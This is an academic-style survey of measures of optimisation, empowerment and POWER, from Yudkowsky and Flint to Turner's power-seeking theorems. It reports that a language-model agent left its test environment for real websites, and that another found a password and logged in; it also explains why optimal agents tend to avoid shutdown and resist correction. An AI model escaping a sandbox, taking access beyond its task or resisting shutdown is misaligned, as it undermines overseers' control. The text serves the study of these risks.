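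A high score is evidence of an optimiser only if we have some idea of how powerful an optimiser would be. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that if any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was present, even though a result that good occurs by chance only once in 1,024 times.

### Can the measure include how much better an outcome is?

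Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so a second choice that is almost as good as the first counts the same as one that is barely better than the worst. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure based on a utility function. They first tried replacing the share of default probability with the share of default expected utility, measured upwards from the worst outcome. They rejected this because it depends too much on the worst outcome, even if that outcome can't happen. In the four-outcome world with random actions, reaching B would score 0.93 bits. Adding an impossible fifth outcome with a utility of −1,000 would raise the score to 2.58 bits.

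In a second post in 2023, they listed six formal requirements for a better measure:

- A small change in probabilities or utilities changes the score only slightly.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores 0.
- An action with higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
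- If an agent chooses between two actions by a lottery, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by their chances.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also wanted the measure to be interesting, meaning it should reveal something expected utility doesn't. But they proved that the only measures meeting all six requirements are forms of expected utility, shifted so that the default is 0 and divided by some scale. One such measure takes the expected utility of an action, subtracts the default expected utility, and divides by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. In the four-outcome world, if we use B and C to set the scale and random actions as the default, reaching B scores 0.68 and reaching A scores −0.02. These are just the rewards of 1 and 0.3 minus about 0.32. A more complicated scale might still be interesting, and they describe their theorem as only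 "moderately strong evidence" against the project.

Yudkowsky's measure breaks three of the requirements. It doesn't give 0 to an action that matches the default, as in the coin-tossing example. It can also jump. If we gradually raised the reward at C from 0 to 1, the score for reaching B would stay at 2.58 bits until the two rewards were equal, and then drop at once to 1.58.

Optimisation power is also sometimes higher for the worse action. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. One action guarantees the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. Another action is an even gamble between the worst outcome and the best. Its expected utility is only 2, but it scores 0 bits half the time and 1.58 bits the other half, for an average of 0.79. Someone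 who tried to maximise optimisation power would take the gamble and get less utility on average.

Altair doesn't see this as a failure. He argues that optimisation requires only a ranking of states, and that we need to quantify how much better one state is than another only when choosing between uncertain outcomes. On this view, optimisation power describes what happened, and we shouldn't use it to decide what to do.

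The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested keeping the first five requirements and dropping the sixth. He first measures disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities from their default values, whether or not the change is useful. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that could have produced at least as much expected utility. An agent that causes a large disturbance for a small benefit gets credit only for the small disturbance that would have been enough.

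MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions in bits. If p is the default and q is the new distribution, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

In the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the default expected utility is 2.33. The least disturbing way to raise it to 3 is to change the probabilities from one third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This change has a divergence of 0.14 bits, so the certain middle outcome scores 0.14. The gamble lowers expected utility to 2, so its score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore the default level, about 0.02 bits. With a score of about −0.02, the gamble now correctly ranks below the certain outcome.

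Without the sixth requirement, however, an action's score is no longer an average of scores for its possible outcomes, so we can say how much optimisation the action involved but not how much a particular result represents. The score also depends on the choice of divergence. In the form above, the divergence is infinite whenever the new distribution rules out something that the default allowed, so an agent certain to reach B would have an infinite score. If we swap p and q, the agent scores 2.58 bits, the same as in Yudkowsky's measure.

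John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, seems at first to offer a way to measure utility in bits. He describes optimising a system as making its state easier to describe in a code that gives shorter descriptions to outcomes with higher utility, much as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter E. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility is then the same as choosing the one whose outcome has the shortest expected description.

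The result is correct, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that it doesn't provide a natural unit, because the number of bits depends on a utility scale that we are free to choose. If the code assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, one extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit. In the four-outcome world, B has a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0, so B's description is 1 bit shorter than C's. If we multiply all the rewards by 100, the agent makes the same choices, but the difference becomes 100 bits.

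### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, avoids the default distribution by defining optimisation as something a whole physical system does. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if something disturbs it. Flint therefore judges optimisation by whether the system would still reach its target states after a disturbance, rather than by how improbable the final state was.

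One of his examples is a short computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1, checks which direction reduces the error, takes a small step that way, and repeats. If someone changes the current guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and converges on the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference. A team of builders is similar, because they will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls moving on a table are different, because if we nudge one, the balls will probably come to rest somewhere else.

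Optimisation in this sense is a matter of degree. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier will stop it. A robot built to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. They are also more fragile in other ways, since a tiny change to the robot's memory could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. Flint treats retargetability, which is how easily a system's target can be changed without weakening the system, as a separate property. The robot is much more retargetable than the ball.

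In the four-outcome world, an agent that goes to B forms an optimizing system with a small basin. It reaches B from start, or from hub if something moves it there. But if something moves it to A, C or D, it stays there for good. An agent that goes to A has an even smaller basin because it can't reach A from hub. Comparing basins, unlike measuring optimization power, requires no assumption about what would have happened by default.

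Flint's definition still requires some choices. To call the target set small, we need a way to compare the sizes of sets of states, and this can be as disputable as a default distribution. We also need to choose a time span, because any isolated system eventually runs out of power and decays. Flint suggests either assuming an external power source or asking whether the system moves towards its target up to some time T. He also lists several ways in which systems can be more or less robust but doesn't combine them into a single score, so we can't use his definition to say that one system exerts twice as much optimisation as another.

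Its main advantage is in cases where comparison with a default gives the wrong answer. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) considers definitions by which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. A bottle cap would count as an optimiser because it keeps far more water in the bottle than there would otherwise be, but it is only a rigid object designed for that purpose. Yudkowsky can exclude the cap because it is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as something with a goal. Filan, who credits the example to Demski, therefore adds a harder case. His liver is complicated, and he would earn no money without it, but it isn't trying to increase his bank balance.

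Flint replies that the bottle cap fails his test because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there. The target set is no smaller than the basin, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, which would be different because it would find ways to stay on the bottle however we tried to remove it. In the liver example, Flint considers the optimizing system to be the person and the surrounding economy, and he thinks asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

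Filan later found the opposite kind of counterexample, a real optimiser that makes the result less likely. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go well while the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, even though he is trying to win. If Shin would win 99% of the time, Filan's victory would count as only about 0.01 bits of optimisation. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case correctly, at least if the opponent is weak enough for him to recover from setbacks.

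Filan still wants a definition based on a system's internal workings, which Flint's definition doesn't provide. His original concern was that engineers might train an AI that contains an optimiser without realising it, and that they should be able to discover this before running it. A test based on how a system responds to disturbance requires us to run the system or predict its behaviour. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced the kind of definition he wanted.

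### Optimisation without an agent

A ball rolling into a valley fits Flint's definition, and so does a tree that regrows after someone cuts off its branches, but few people would call the ball an agent. Altair accepts this result and separates optimisation from agency. For him, optimisation occurs whenever a system's state moves up some ranking over time, and agents are one kind of optimiser. When a reader of his draft suggested that a solar flare might count as optimisation, he agreed that it probably would.

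In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair says he thinks an agent also has a world model and a utility function. Imagine five states ranked from worst to best, with the agent in the middle one. One action gives it a 70% chance of moving up one place and a 30% chance of moving down one. Another gives it a 60% chance of moving up two places and a 40% chance of moving down two. The ranking alone can't settle which action is better. The agent needs the world model to predict these chances and the utility function to weigh them. Natural selection has neither, and works by producing mutations and letting some of the organisms die. A ball in a valley doesn't compare possible routes.

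*Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of Altair's research group Dovetail, similarly counts simple attractors as optimisers and describes agents as the more interesting class. It also states that researchers have no agreed formal definition of an optimising system. Altair works on the broader idea first because he expects agents to be easier to understand once researchers agree about optimisation. Other researchers start with agents and look for a test of goal-directedness, meaning how well we can explain or predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal.

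## How much could an agent control, whatever it wanted?

We can measure an agent's control without knowing what it wants by counting the different futures it could reliably bring about. Empowerment expresses this count in bits. Unlike optimisation power, it doesn't depend on the agent's preferences or a default outcome, but we still have to choose what the agent can sense and how many steps to look ahead.

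The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They wanted a single quantity that could guide any organism when it had no specific goal. They noticed that chimpanzees compete for status, people want money, and good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. Status, money and available moves all give an individual more options later.

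### Actions as a message

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as a message it sends through the environment to its own sensors. If the agent can take a hundred different actions but always perceives the same result, no message gets through and the agent has no control. If it can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart, it can send 1 bit.

Mutual information measures how much the later sensor reading, S, reveals about the actions, A:

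I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the entropy of the reading, the average number of bits needed to specify it. H(S|A) is the average number still needed by someone who already knows the actions. Subtracting H(S|A) from H(S) removes any variety that the actions don't explain. For example, if three outcomes are equally likely whatever the agent does, both terms are 1.58 bits and the mutual information is 0.

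Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent in the four-outcome world that always goes to B sends the same message every time, so its mutual information is 0, although it controls its destination perfectly. An agent that picks at random at each step scores 1.79 bits. To measure what an agent could do, regardless of its habits, Klyubin and colleagues take the maximum over every way it could distribute its choices among sequences of n actions:

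E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S)

Here S is the sensor reading after the last action. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a communication channel. The action sequences are fixed in advance, so the agent can't react to what it senses along the way. Allowing it to do so can raise the maximum.

When every action sequence has only one result, H(S|A) is 0, and mutual information is highest when all the reachable readings are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states the agent can tell apart. The table gives the values for the four-outcome world, assuming the agent has to move whenever it can.

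| State | Reachable in one step | Empowerment | Reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | A, hub | 1 bit | A, B, C, D | 2 bits |
| hub | B, C, D | 1.58 bits | B, C, D | 1.58 bits |
| A, B, C or D | itself | 0 bits | itself | 0 bits |

At a horizon of one step, an agent has more control at hub than at start. At two steps it has more at start, because an agent that has gone to hub can no longer reach A. If the agent can also stand still, hub scores 2 bits at both horizons, while start scores 1.58 bits at one step and 2.58 bits at two, so the ranking still reverses.

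### What the agent senses and how far it looks

Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can perceive. In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive any result, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to your empowerment.

Their first paper shows how large this effect can be. An agent on an endless grid of squares can move to a neighbouring square or stay put, so after five steps it can be in any of 61 squares, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. The researchers then add a box that the agent can push. If the agent senses the box's position, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it can bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's. If it can't sense the box, its empowerment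 stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it can push the box just as well.

An agent's control also depends on what it knows about its present situation. Suppose a button opens a door if it is shut and shuts it if it is open. An agent that knows the door's position can choose whether it ends up open or shut, which is 1 bit of control. If the agent has no idea whether the door is open, its choice to press the button or not carries no information about the door's final position. In a 2013 review also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani report the more general result that, on average, an agent's empowerment never decreases when it can distinguish more of the states it might be in.

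Klyubin and colleagues tested how the horizon affects empowerment in a maze of 100 squares. With a one-step horizon, a square's empowerment depends only on how many walls surround it. With ten steps, it largely reflects how central the square is, and squares with high empowerment tend to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. If the horizon were long enough for an agent to reach every square from anywhere, all squares would score 6.64 bits and the measure would no longer distinguish between them. The choice of horizon should therefore depend on the size of the environment.

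The researchers also suggest how empowerment could account for danger. Once a predator has eaten the agent, all the agent's actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is 0. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high will avoid the predator, even if nobody has given it the goal of survival.

But an agent that only maximises empowerment may never use the options it preserves. Suppose an agent in the four-outcome world can stand still and always moves to the most empowered state within reach. With a one-step horizon it goes to hub and stays there, and with a two-step horizon it never leaves start. It collects no reward in either case. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment maximiser won't seek out a goal state unless that state is highly empowered. They present empowerment as a measure of how prepared an agent is, which could guide it when it has no more specific task.

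### Forces towards more possible paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, made a stronger claim about intelligence. They proposed that adaptive behaviour might arise from a force that pushes a physical system towards states with a greater variety of possible futures. The force is

F = T ∇S(x, τ)

where S(x, τ) is the entropy of the paths that the system could follow from its present state x during the next τ seconds. The symbol ∇S means the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. The horizon τ has a role similar to the number of steps in empowerment, and the force disappears as τ approaches 0.

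Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in several simple systems. It pushed a particle in a box towards the centre, where the particle had the most room to move in any direction. In another simulation, it made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and keep it balanced. They explain that the cart can easily move an upright pole to any other angle. The force produced interesting behaviour only if τ was longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole needs to swing through a half circle.

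Two further simulations imitated tests of animal intelligence. In the first, a large disk stood for an animal, and a small disk lay out of its reach inside a narrow tube. The large disk struck another small disk, which entered the tube and knocked the trapped one free. Freeing the disk increased the variety of possible paths because the calculation covers the movements of every object in the system. In the second, two disks in separate compartments pushed down on the ends of a string at the same moment, which pulled an object within reach of both. Nobody had specified these tasks as goals. However, the simulation calculated possible futures from the exact physics of each system, while an animal would have to learn something similar from experience.

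Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that the formula can't explain these results, because the force should be zero. If time passes in discrete steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, and each step's entropy depends only on how widely the random disturbances are spread. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's examples this spread is the same in every state, so the total is the same from every starting point and doesn't rise in any direction. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin before every step has the same number of equally likely sequences of tosses ahead wherever they stand, even if many of those sequences lead to the same place.

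The walls of the box don't solve the problem because, as Kappen points out, the simulated collisions are elastic. A path that bounces off a wall is the mirror image of one that would have continued through it, so no variety is lost. If time is continuous, path entropy becomes infinite unless we measure it relative to some standard motion, and the original paper doesn't specify one. Kappen accepts that the argument might fail if part of the system is unobserved. That exception could explain the tool and string results, but not the particle or the pole.

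*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) avoids Kappen's objection by defining a generalised form of empowerment that includes a modified version of the causal entropic force as a special case. In this version, the agent pushes the system at the start, and the measure is how much information about that push could appear in the path that follows. Random disturbances no longer count as variety. The measure depends on how sensitive the system is to the agent's actions, which can differ between states even if the noise doesn't.

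For weak actions, they show that generalised empowerment is approximately the maximum of

½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ)

where ρᵢ is how strongly the system amplifies pushes in direction i, and σᵢ is how much of a limited supply of energy the agent spends on that direction. A pole balanced upright has high empowerment because even a tiny push has a large effect on where it goes next. A controller that maximised this quantity balanced an inverted pendulum without any reward. So the pole example can still support a link between balancing and keeping options open, but the explanation now depends on control over the paths, and their entropy alone isn't enough.

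### Using options instead of keeping them

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a major goal of intelligence is to occupy as many different paths of actions and states as possible. Its agent maximises the discounted sum of the entropy of its actions and the entropy of the resulting states. This agent has to take varied actions, whereas empowerment gives an agent credit for varied actions it could take.

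In the four-outcome world, if γ is close to 1, the new agent goes right about three times in four and then picks at random, so it visits A, B, C and D about equally often and still has no preference for B. The same distribution gives start its 2 bits of empowerment, but here the agent actually behaves that way.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the two principles in simulations. In a four-room building where agents had limited energy, an empowerment maximiser alternated between the middle of a room and a source of food. Their own agent explored all four rooms, but went straight to the food when its energy was low. With a pole on a cart, the empowerment maximiser kept the pole nearly upright, while their agent swung it from side to side.

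An agent that values varied states can also be attracted to pure noise. When the researchers made one room move the agent at random regardless of its actions, the agent spent more time there as they increased the weight on state entropy. It spent less time there when they raised γ, because it then gave more weight to its future food supply. An agent that maximizes empowerment is not attracted to this kind of noise, because random movement carries no information about what the agent did.

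### How much control language models exercise

A skilled agent and a clumsy one in the same position have the same empowerment, because the maximum covers everything that either could do. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, wanted to compare how well AI agents act, so they measured the control that each agent exercises. They call this effective empowerment:

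E(π) = average of I(a; s*|s)

Here s is a state that the agent encounters under its policy π, a is the action it takes there, and s* is a later state. The delay between s and s* is k steps with probability (1−γ)γᵏ, so nearer states count more. The formula uses the actions that the agent actually takes and contains no maximum.

An agent that always does the same thing in a given state therefore has an effective empowerment of 0, even if it always goes to B. The measure is informative only if the agent's behaviour varies, so Song and colleagues give their agents many different tasks. If we sent an agent in the four-outcome world to A, B, C and D equally often and it always arrived, its first move would give 0.81 bits of information about where it ended up, and its choice at the hub would give 1.58 bits.

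Language-model agents read and write text, and two sentences may describe the same state in different words, so the researchers can't count how often each state follows each action. Their method, EELMA, converts each text into a short list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then trains a neural network to distinguish the observation that came later from decoys. The network makes one prediction from the current observation alone and another from the observation and the action together. The more the action helps to identify the true future, the more information it carries about that future. EELMA estimates this information as the average difference between the two predictions' scores.

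Song and colleagues checked their method, EELMA, on text versions of two small environments, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate effective empowerment directly. The rank correlations between its estimates and the true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When they rephrased the observations in varied language, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits on the grid, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

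In both games, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers also calculated the maximum that each environment allowed. As they added boxes or disks, the agents reached a smaller share of this maximum and earned less reward. This comparison helps separate an agent's skill from the opportunities its environment offers.

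The results were less consistent on more realistic tasks. WebArena is a set of imitation websites where agents carry out errands. On three of its four sites, the correlation between effective empowerment and discounted reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, though each correlation was based on only four models. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not reaching the right page. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

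The agreement also depends on measuring success by discounted reward, which penalises slow agents. OpenAI's o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o on three of the four sites, but it usually took more steps. GPT-4o had higher discounted reward and higher effective empowerment on every site.

| WebArena site | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o3 | Bits, GPT-4o | Bits, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
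| Shopping | 12.8% | 15.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Shopping admin | 14.8% | 17.0% | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GitLab | 14.4% | 12.2% | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Reddit | 14.2% | 17.1% | 0.71 | 0.39 |

Some agents scored well for control that did not help with their tasks. On the imitation Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for real websites in about 40% of its attempts. This gave it access to many more states and raised its effective empowerment, although it did poorly on the tasks.

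A similar problem arose on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve customers by calling software tools. On airline tasks, three Qwen models of increasing size scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, the same order as their rewards. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3 to 7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages, so their actions carried a lot of information about what they would see next. The correlation over both kinds of task was 0.71, but it was calculated from only six points.

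One of Song and colleagues' experiments suggests that their measure could help people monitor agents for unexpected access to a system, a use that doesn't depend on predicting success. They changed the shopping administration site so that agents had to find a password on another page and log in. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.27 bits, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. Logging in earned no reward, but it still registered as a gain in control on their measure.

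The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect a link with performance. They assume that rewards are spread over states uniformly at random, that the agent can reach every state, and that it is more likely to take actions with higher value. For γ close to 1, they then derive

√E ≤ (β/e) J

where J is the agent's expected discounted reward averaged over goals, plus a bonus for varied actions, β is how strongly it favours better actions, and e is about 2.718. With β fixed, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of J, but low effective empowerment doesn't rule out a high one. Real tasks are unlikely to spread their rewards so evenly, as the shopping and retail results illustrate.

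### Is empowerment a measure of intelligence?

In its original form, empowerment describes an agent's position and equipment more than its skill. The same agent has 2 bits at the start and 0 at A, though it is equally intelligent in both places. A person would similarly lose empowerment by going to prison and gain it by inheriting a fortune. This is the same objection Hanson made to optimisation power. Effective empowerment depends on skill, but also heavily on the environment. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and generally weaker model than GPT-4o, scored 0.50 bits on the shopping site, more than GPT-4o scored on shopping administration. Comparisons therefore make most sense between agents in the same environment.

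An agent's environment includes other agents. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat the actions of others as noise that interferes with an agent's control over its own future. They simulated two agents joined by a tendon, each maximising its own empowerment. The stronger agent came to dominate when their strengths were unequal, and the two cooperated when their strengths were similar. An agent could therefore lose empowerment because its neighbour had become stronger, even if its own abilities had not changed.

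Empowerment also counts options in full even if the agent never uses them, and it falls when the agent does use them. Going from start to B reduces the agent's two-step empowerment from 2 bits to 0, but if the agent wanted B, the same two moves represent 2.58 bits of optimisation power compared with random actions.

Finally, every distinguishable outcome counts equally, however good or bad it is. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. We could account for this without choosing a single goal by averaging over many. POWER, for example, measures the average value an optimal agent could obtain from a state across a range of possible goals.

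## How does the power to reach many goals depend on patience?

An impatient agent's power depends on how many choices its next step offers, while a patient agent's depends on how many places it can eventually reach. The same move can therefore increase power for one agent and reduce it for the other. A measure called POWER quantifies this difference. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) used it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to clarify a dispute about reinforcement learning. Some researchers expected intelligent agents to seek resources and power whatever their objectives, while others replied that machines need not have humanlike instincts for power.

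### Averaging over goals

Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. The agent receives a state's reward at every step it spends there, so in this version of the four-outcome world, staying at B pays again and again. The formula is

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

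V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The average is over reward functions drawn from a distribution that someone has to choose.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that first reward. It then multiplies by (1−γ)/γ because the remaining total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. For example, an agent that stays forever in a state with reward r collects γr + γ²r + γ³r + …, which sums to γr/(1−γ). Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives r, so POWER is on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

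Suppose each of the six states in the four-outcome world has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent at A has no choice and receives A's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent at hub can pick the best of B, C and D. The best of n such draws averages n/(n+1), so hub has a POWER of 3/4. Neither figure depends on γ, because the agent's next step takes it to the state where it will stay.

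At start, γ matters. Going left is worth a per step, where a is the reward at A. Going right is worth (1−γ)h + γm, where h is the reward at hub and m is the best of the rewards at B, C and D. The POWER of start is the average of whichever is larger. If γ is close to 0, the agent compares only the rewards at A and hub, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. If γ is close to 1, the single step at hub hardly matters, so the agent in effect picks the best of four final states, which averages 4/5. For any γ, the result is

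POWER(start, γ) = 2/3 + γ/24 + 11γ²/120

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | start | hub | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| close to 1 | unlimited | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Start overtakes hub in POWER when the discount factor γ is about 0.75, which gives an effective horizon of about four steps. Their order also reversed when we lengthened the horizon for empowerment, but we had to choose that number of steps ourselves, whereas POWER uses the agent's own discount factor.

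### Which moves gain power?

One action seeks more power than another, in Turner and colleagues' sense, if it leads on average to states with higher POWER. Going right from start always seeks more power than going left, since hub has a POWER of 3/4 and A has 1/2. But whether going right raises or lowers the agent's POWER depends on its discount factor γ. If γ is close to 0, POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4, because the agent will have three choices for its next step instead of two. If γ is close to 1, POWER falls from 4/5 to 3/4, because the agent can no longer reach A.

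*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner and Riggs, 2019) gives an everyday example. Two roommates can't agree on where to get ice cream today or where to live next year, so one chooses the shop and the other chooses the home. The first has gained power over the near future and the second over the distant future.

Now suppose the agent can stand still in any state. With γ close to 0, start has a POWER of 3/4 (the best of start, A and hub) and hub has 4/5 (the best of hub, B, C and D), so the agent seeks more power by moving to hub. With γ close to 1, start has 6/7, because the agent can settle in any of the six states, while hub still has 4/5, so a patient agent seeks the most power by staying at start.

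This is true in any environment where the agent can stay put. Whatever it could reach by moving now, it can also reach by staying and making the same move later. At γ = 1 (the limit as γ approaches 1), only the long-run average reward per step matters, and delay doesn't reduce it, so no move can lead to more POWER than staying does.

An agent that always sought the most POWER might therefore never act, like the empowerment maximiser that never left start. But an agent with a goal usually has to give up POWER at some point. Staying at start forever is best only if start has the highest reward of the six states, which is true for one goal in six. Turner and Riggs compare agents with goals to consumers, who earn money in order to spend it.

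The results also depend on which goals are averaged. If every goal assigned a reward of 1 to A and 0 to everything else, A would have a POWER of 1 and hub would have 0. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end has the highest possible POWER under some distribution over goals. To say that agents in general tend to seek power, they needed a claim that did not rely on one particular distribution.

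### The power-seeking theorem

They wanted to make precise the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to this thesis, some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by taking a reward function and considering every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, whatever the starting reward function, it is optimal under at least as many of these arrangements as any other action.

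For example, the original four-outcome world had rewards of 0.3 and 1 and gave 0 everywhere else. There are 30 ways to place these rewards on the six states. At γ = 1, going right is better in 21 of them, going left is better in 7, and the other 2 are ties. Whenever left is better, A has a higher reward than each of B, C and D, so swapping the rewards at A and B makes right better. Each placement that favors left therefore has a matching one that favors right, and right is also better when C or D has the highest reward of the four outcomes.

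The main theorem extends this argument to other environments. It compares sets of long-run outcomes, where each outcome is a state or repeating cycle of states in which an agent can end up. Suppose one set contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose also that neither set shares any states with the remaining outcomes that could be best for some goal. Then, for most reward functions, policies that maximise average reward are at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller.

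Such policies therefore tend not to end up in any particular final state if the agent can choose from at least two others. Models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a single final state, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost can do nothing more, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

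The theorem guarantees only that the larger set is best for at least as many goals as the smaller one, but it can be best for many more. Turner and Riggs describe a position in tic-tac-toe where one move continues the game and can lead to five final boards, while each of the other five moves ends the game at once. If each final board has a random reward and the agent is patient, the move that continues the game is best for 50% of goals, and each of the others is best for 10%.

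A companion result holds for every value of γ but requires a stricter symmetry, in which the paths match step by step. The four-outcome world does not meet this condition because only the path to the right includes a step at hub. With uniform random rewards, going right from start is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/4, which rises from about 1/2 for a very impatient agent to about 3/4 for a very patient one.

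An action can lead to more POWER than another and still be optimal for fewer goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals. POWER is an average of values, so a large benefit for a minority of goals can outweigh a small loss for the majority.

### What the theorem leaves open about trained systems

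An optimal policy can exploit options that no real agent would find. In that sense almost anyone has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an environment where going left leads to two outcomes that are easy to reach. Going right leads to one easy outcome and two others that each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. POWER is higher for going right, but an agent that hasn't discovered the two special actions has more options it can use on the left.

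They therefore suggest a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best policy that exists. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent in this environment that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach the three easy outcomes scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach every outcome scores 5/6. This version depends on the agent's knowledge as well as its position, which makes it closer to a measure of intelligence.

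Turner and colleagues caution that training rarely produces optimal policies and that real-world agents seldom observe the whole state. They write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, or explain when an agent that seeks POWER would take it from others. They also acknowledge that counting all reward functions equally is a poor guide to which ones people will choose, because designers usually try to specify good ones.

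In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality. They found similar tendencies in any retargetable decision-maker, meaning that changing some parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Since an agent that survives can reach more outcomes than one that doesn't, most settings of the parameter lead to survival. In his dissertation, Turner (2022) concluded that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with ours.

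But this reasoning still requires a link between the reward developers use in training and the goal the agent acquires. Turner and colleagues added a footnote to a later version of their paper, saying the paper assumes that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals reasonably well. They write that this is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but not of every system. Turner has since described reward as a signal that adjusts a system's behavior and need not become one of the system's goals.

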